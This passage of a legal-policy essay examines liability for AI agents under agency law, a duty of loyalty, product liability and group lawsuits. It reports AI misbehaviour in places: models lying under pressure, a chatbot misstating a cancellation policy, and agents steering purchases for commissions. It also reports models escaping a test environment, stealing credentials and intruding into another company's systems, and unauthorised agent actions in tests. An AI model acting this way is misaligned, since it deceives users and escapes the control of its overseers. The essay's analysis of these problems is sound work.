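Possible fixes create new problems. An agent that valued its own money would have the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. A second AI system could monitor the first at the same speed but might have similar weaknesses.

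The law therefore has to influence the companies and people involved. Kolt would divide liability according to who could best have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. For a false claim about company policy, that is often the deployer, which knows the policy and sets the agent's target. But the developer should share the cost if it knew that its model tended to lie under pressure and did not warn its customers.

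Kolt also warns against copying agency law too literally. A principal's liability often depends on how much control she had over the agent, so a company could reduce its liability by supervising its AI less. A better model is the Restatement's rule that principals are liable for carelessness in selecting, training and supervising their agents. But the Restatement also requires more care from agents with special skills, so large developers might avoid building specialised AI agents and leave the work to companies with fewer resources.

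### Desai and Riedl's technical answer

Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. They also reject the idea that software is legally an agent, but they use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve and argue that many of the solutions already exist.

The main example is the application programming interface (API), a set of rules that lets one program request something from another. An agent buying a book has to send the shop's API the right information, including proof of the user's identity and a valid means of payment. The shop can refuse the request, limit how many requests the agent makes or ban the agent. Developers also train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, so many models will refuse a malicious instruction before they reach an API.

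Desai and Riedl add that an agent should explain its plan before it does something irreversible. Suppose a user tells her agent to get an urgent document to another city by 9 a.m., and it chooses a $150 courier over a $75 one. If it tells her before booking that it chose this courier because she said "urgent" and set no price limit, she can correct it.

Desai and Riedl disagree with Kolt most clearly about monitoring. Kolt doubts that it will work because AI agents are fast and opaque. Desai and Riedl respond that software can be monitored better than a human agent, because engineers can require it to report what it does and leave it little room to disobey. They criticize Kolt for testing remedies designed for people, which they think were predictably unsuited to machines. They also consider Kolt's principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability too vague for an engineer to build from.

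The two accounts partly overlap. Kolt accepts that agents can keep detailed records, but stresses that outsiders rarely see them and that nobody fully understands the underlying models. Desai and Riedl agree that the companies behind agents must be responsible for them. Their main disagreement with Kolt is over whether existing technical controls are mostly sufficient or governments need to build new institutions.

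Events since then have strengthened Kolt's side. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) says OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a closed test environment, stolen credentials and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute then reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases. These were tests of advanced models rather than ordinary shopping tasks, but they show that a login requirement does not always stop an agent.

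Technical controls are better at limiting what an agent does than what it says. A shop's API can reject an order for 1,000 pizzas, but it can't check whether a statement in a chat is true. An API can still reduce the opportunity to deceive. For example, a subscription service could connect its agent to an API that cancels the plan on the customer's first clear request, so the agent has no time to argue.

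### What a duty of loyalty would forbid

Desai and Riedl identify loyalty as one large gap in the technical controls. In agency law, a human agent must put the principal's interests ahead of his own. Kolt explains that the agent may not profit personally from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with her, or use her property or confidential information for anyone else's benefit.

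In an example adapted from Desai and Riedl, a user asks an agent to buy a phonograph for less than $450. The agent finds the right model for $300 but buys an identical one for $350, because that seller pays the agent's company a commission. The agent has stayed within its instructions and said nothing false. The user may well be pleased, although she paid $50 more than she needed to.

Training a model to be helpful, harmless and honest does not clearly prevent this. Desai and Riedl cite OpenAI's published rules for its models, whose February 2025 version ranked OpenAI's instructions first, those of the business using the model second and the user's third. In one of OpenAI's examples of correct behavior, an assistant follows a shop's instruction to steer customers away from questions about competitors. Legally, such an assistant would be the shop's agent, even if the customer assumes otherwise.

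A duty of loyalty is hardest to meet when one agent serves both the user and the seller. A human agent can usually act for both sides only if both agree after learning about the conflict. Suppose a marketplace's agent helps a buyer who is willing to pay up to $500 for a sofa, while another of its agents negotiates for the seller. A duty of loyalty would forbid the first agent to reveal the buyer's limit to the second. It would also forbid the marketplace to raise the price based on what the buyer said, unless she had agreed.

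Genasci Smith and colleagues, writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), propose placing this duty on developers and deployers, since software cannot pay damages. They would require these companies to do four things:

- Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
- Prevent the agent from steering users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
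- Use the data that the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
- Obtain the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

The ban on steering goes further than the conflict-of-interest disclosure that the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would require. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure alone is too weak because users often cannot see which options an agent rejected. They give the example of Amazon's shopping agent, which does not tell users how it weighs Amazon's products against alternatives.

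They do not expect American courts to create the duty themselves, because an agency relationship requires more control than users have over these companies. Congress would have to pass a law, and they recommend starting with healthcare and finance, where similar duties already exist. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would forbid agents from benefiting their providers at the user's expense, but it was still a discussion draft in August 2026.

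One objection is that companies also have duties to their shareholders. Lina Khan and David Pozen, whom Kolt cites, wrote in 2019 that a fiduciary (someone with a duty of loyalty) whose loyalties are sharply opposed "teeters on the edge of contradiction". Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that healthcare and finance show that such conflicts can be managed. Their reply is most convincing for specific bans. A court can decide whether a commission changed which phonograph an agent bought, but would find it much harder to decide whether a free, ad-funded assistant serves its users' best interests overall.

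### The wrongful-death suits

The largest private claims against chatbot makers concern deaths. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders, and Google. She alleged that the app was defectively designed, that the company had failed to warn of its dangers, and that it had deceived users, partly because some chatbots presented themselves as real people or therapists.

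In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, which could include a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. She left open whether the chatbot's output was protected speech. Google remained in the case, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product.

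These rulings encouraged other families to sue, but they did not establish that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a claim assumes that they are. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling that the app was a product.

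The parents of Adam Raine, whose death helped prompt the new chatbot laws, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had misused ChatGPT. Causation is likely to be hard to prove in any such case, because many things can contribute to a suicide. Chat logs may help families more than most evidence, since they record what the chatbot said and how the user replied.

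Conway's distinction between defects and ideas is hard to apply to deception. A false statement is an expression, but a tendency to make such statements in order to keep people talking looks more like a design defect. A plaintiff could support the defect argument by showing that another version of the model, or different instructions, would have prevented the lie. Even then, Desai and Riedl doubt that product liability will be a robust remedy for faulty software in the US, where vendors have often been able to disclaim liability.

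### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Companies cannot exclude their liability by contract.

A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product and whether it can keep learning after its release. A developer that still controls the product through updates may also be liable for a defect that appears later.

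The directive covers death, physical injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A teenager who develops clinical depression because of a defective companion chatbot could therefore claim compensation, but someone who only feels hurt or embarrassed could not. The directive also covers damage to property and the loss of personal data, but a person who has lost only money would have to claim under other laws.

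Two rules on evidence should help people who sue over AI. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut the presumption. An injured user would not have to explain how a language model produced a particular sentence.

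It is less certain that a false statement can make an AI system defective. According to the directive's recitals, information is not a product. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company will probably argue that its chatbot's advice is no different. The better view seems to be that producing answers is what the software does, so a persistent tendency to give dangerous ones is a defect in the software. The Court has not yet ruled on this.

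### The cancellation example

Dana's best claim is for negligent misrepresentation. Like Moffatt, she relied on a false statement about a company's own policy, and the service could have checked the agent's answers against that policy. The main obstacle is proving how much of the $180 she lost. In some US states, she would also need a special relationship with the service. A product liability claim would probably fail because she lost only money, which neither the new EU directive nor most American product liability law covers. A duty of loyalty would not help her either, because the agent worked for the service and she had not delegated anything to it. That duty would matter only if she had sent her own agent to cancel and it had accepted a payment to keep her subscribed.

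### Claims too small to bring alone

Few people would pay a lawyer to recover $180. Moffatt brought a claim without a lawyer, but only after months of emails and with a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Users usually cannot see a breach of loyalty, which Genasci Smith and colleagues identify as another problem with relying on private lawsuits. Regulators can act for many customers at once, but they cannot pursue every case.

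A class action lets one customer sue on behalf of many. If 20,000 people each lost $180, their combined claim would be worth $3.6 million, enough to interest a law firm. American courts usually allow such a case only if the questions the customers have in common outweigh the individual ones. That test is hard to meet when an agent writes a different message to each customer and each may have had her own reasons for staying. The lawyers could limit the class to people whose transcripts contain the same false claim. They could also sue under a consumer statute such as New York's, which does not require proof that each customer relied on the statement.

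Many companies avoid class actions by requiring customers, in their terms of service, to take disputes to private arbitration one at a time. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over about $30 in sales tax, the US Supreme Court held that states could not override such a clause just because it blocked class actions. Customers sometimes respond by filing thousands of arbitration claims together. If 5,000 people file and the company must pay $1,500 in fees for each case, it owes $7.5 million before anyone has heard the evidence. Fees that large can force the company to settle, largely regardless of whether the claims are good.

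In the EU, approved consumer organisations can sue for compensation on behalf of a group of consumers. They can use the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which gives individual consumers a right to remedies such as compensation or a price reduction. The directive suits false statements by agents better than product liability does, because it covers financial loss. The success of these group actions depends on whether the organisations have enough money to bring them and whether consumers must sign up individually, which varies between countries.

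Statutory damages could make small claims worth bringing by setting a minimum payment. New York's consumer law lets a deceived customer recover her actual loss or $50, whichever is greater. A court can also order the company to pay her lawyer's fees, and can triple her loss, up to $1,000, if the company broke the law wilfully or knowingly. Dana's $180 could therefore become $540, but the larger sum would again depend on what the company knew.

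Fixed payments can also be far too harsh when software repeats one mistake. If a law awarded $500 for every false statement, an error that reached a million customers would cost the company $500 million, even if few of them lost money. Lawmakers could instead award a modest sum for each affected customer. They could also give companies a financial reason to read their agents' transcripts by reducing that sum for those that find the error themselves, tell their customers and refund them promptly.
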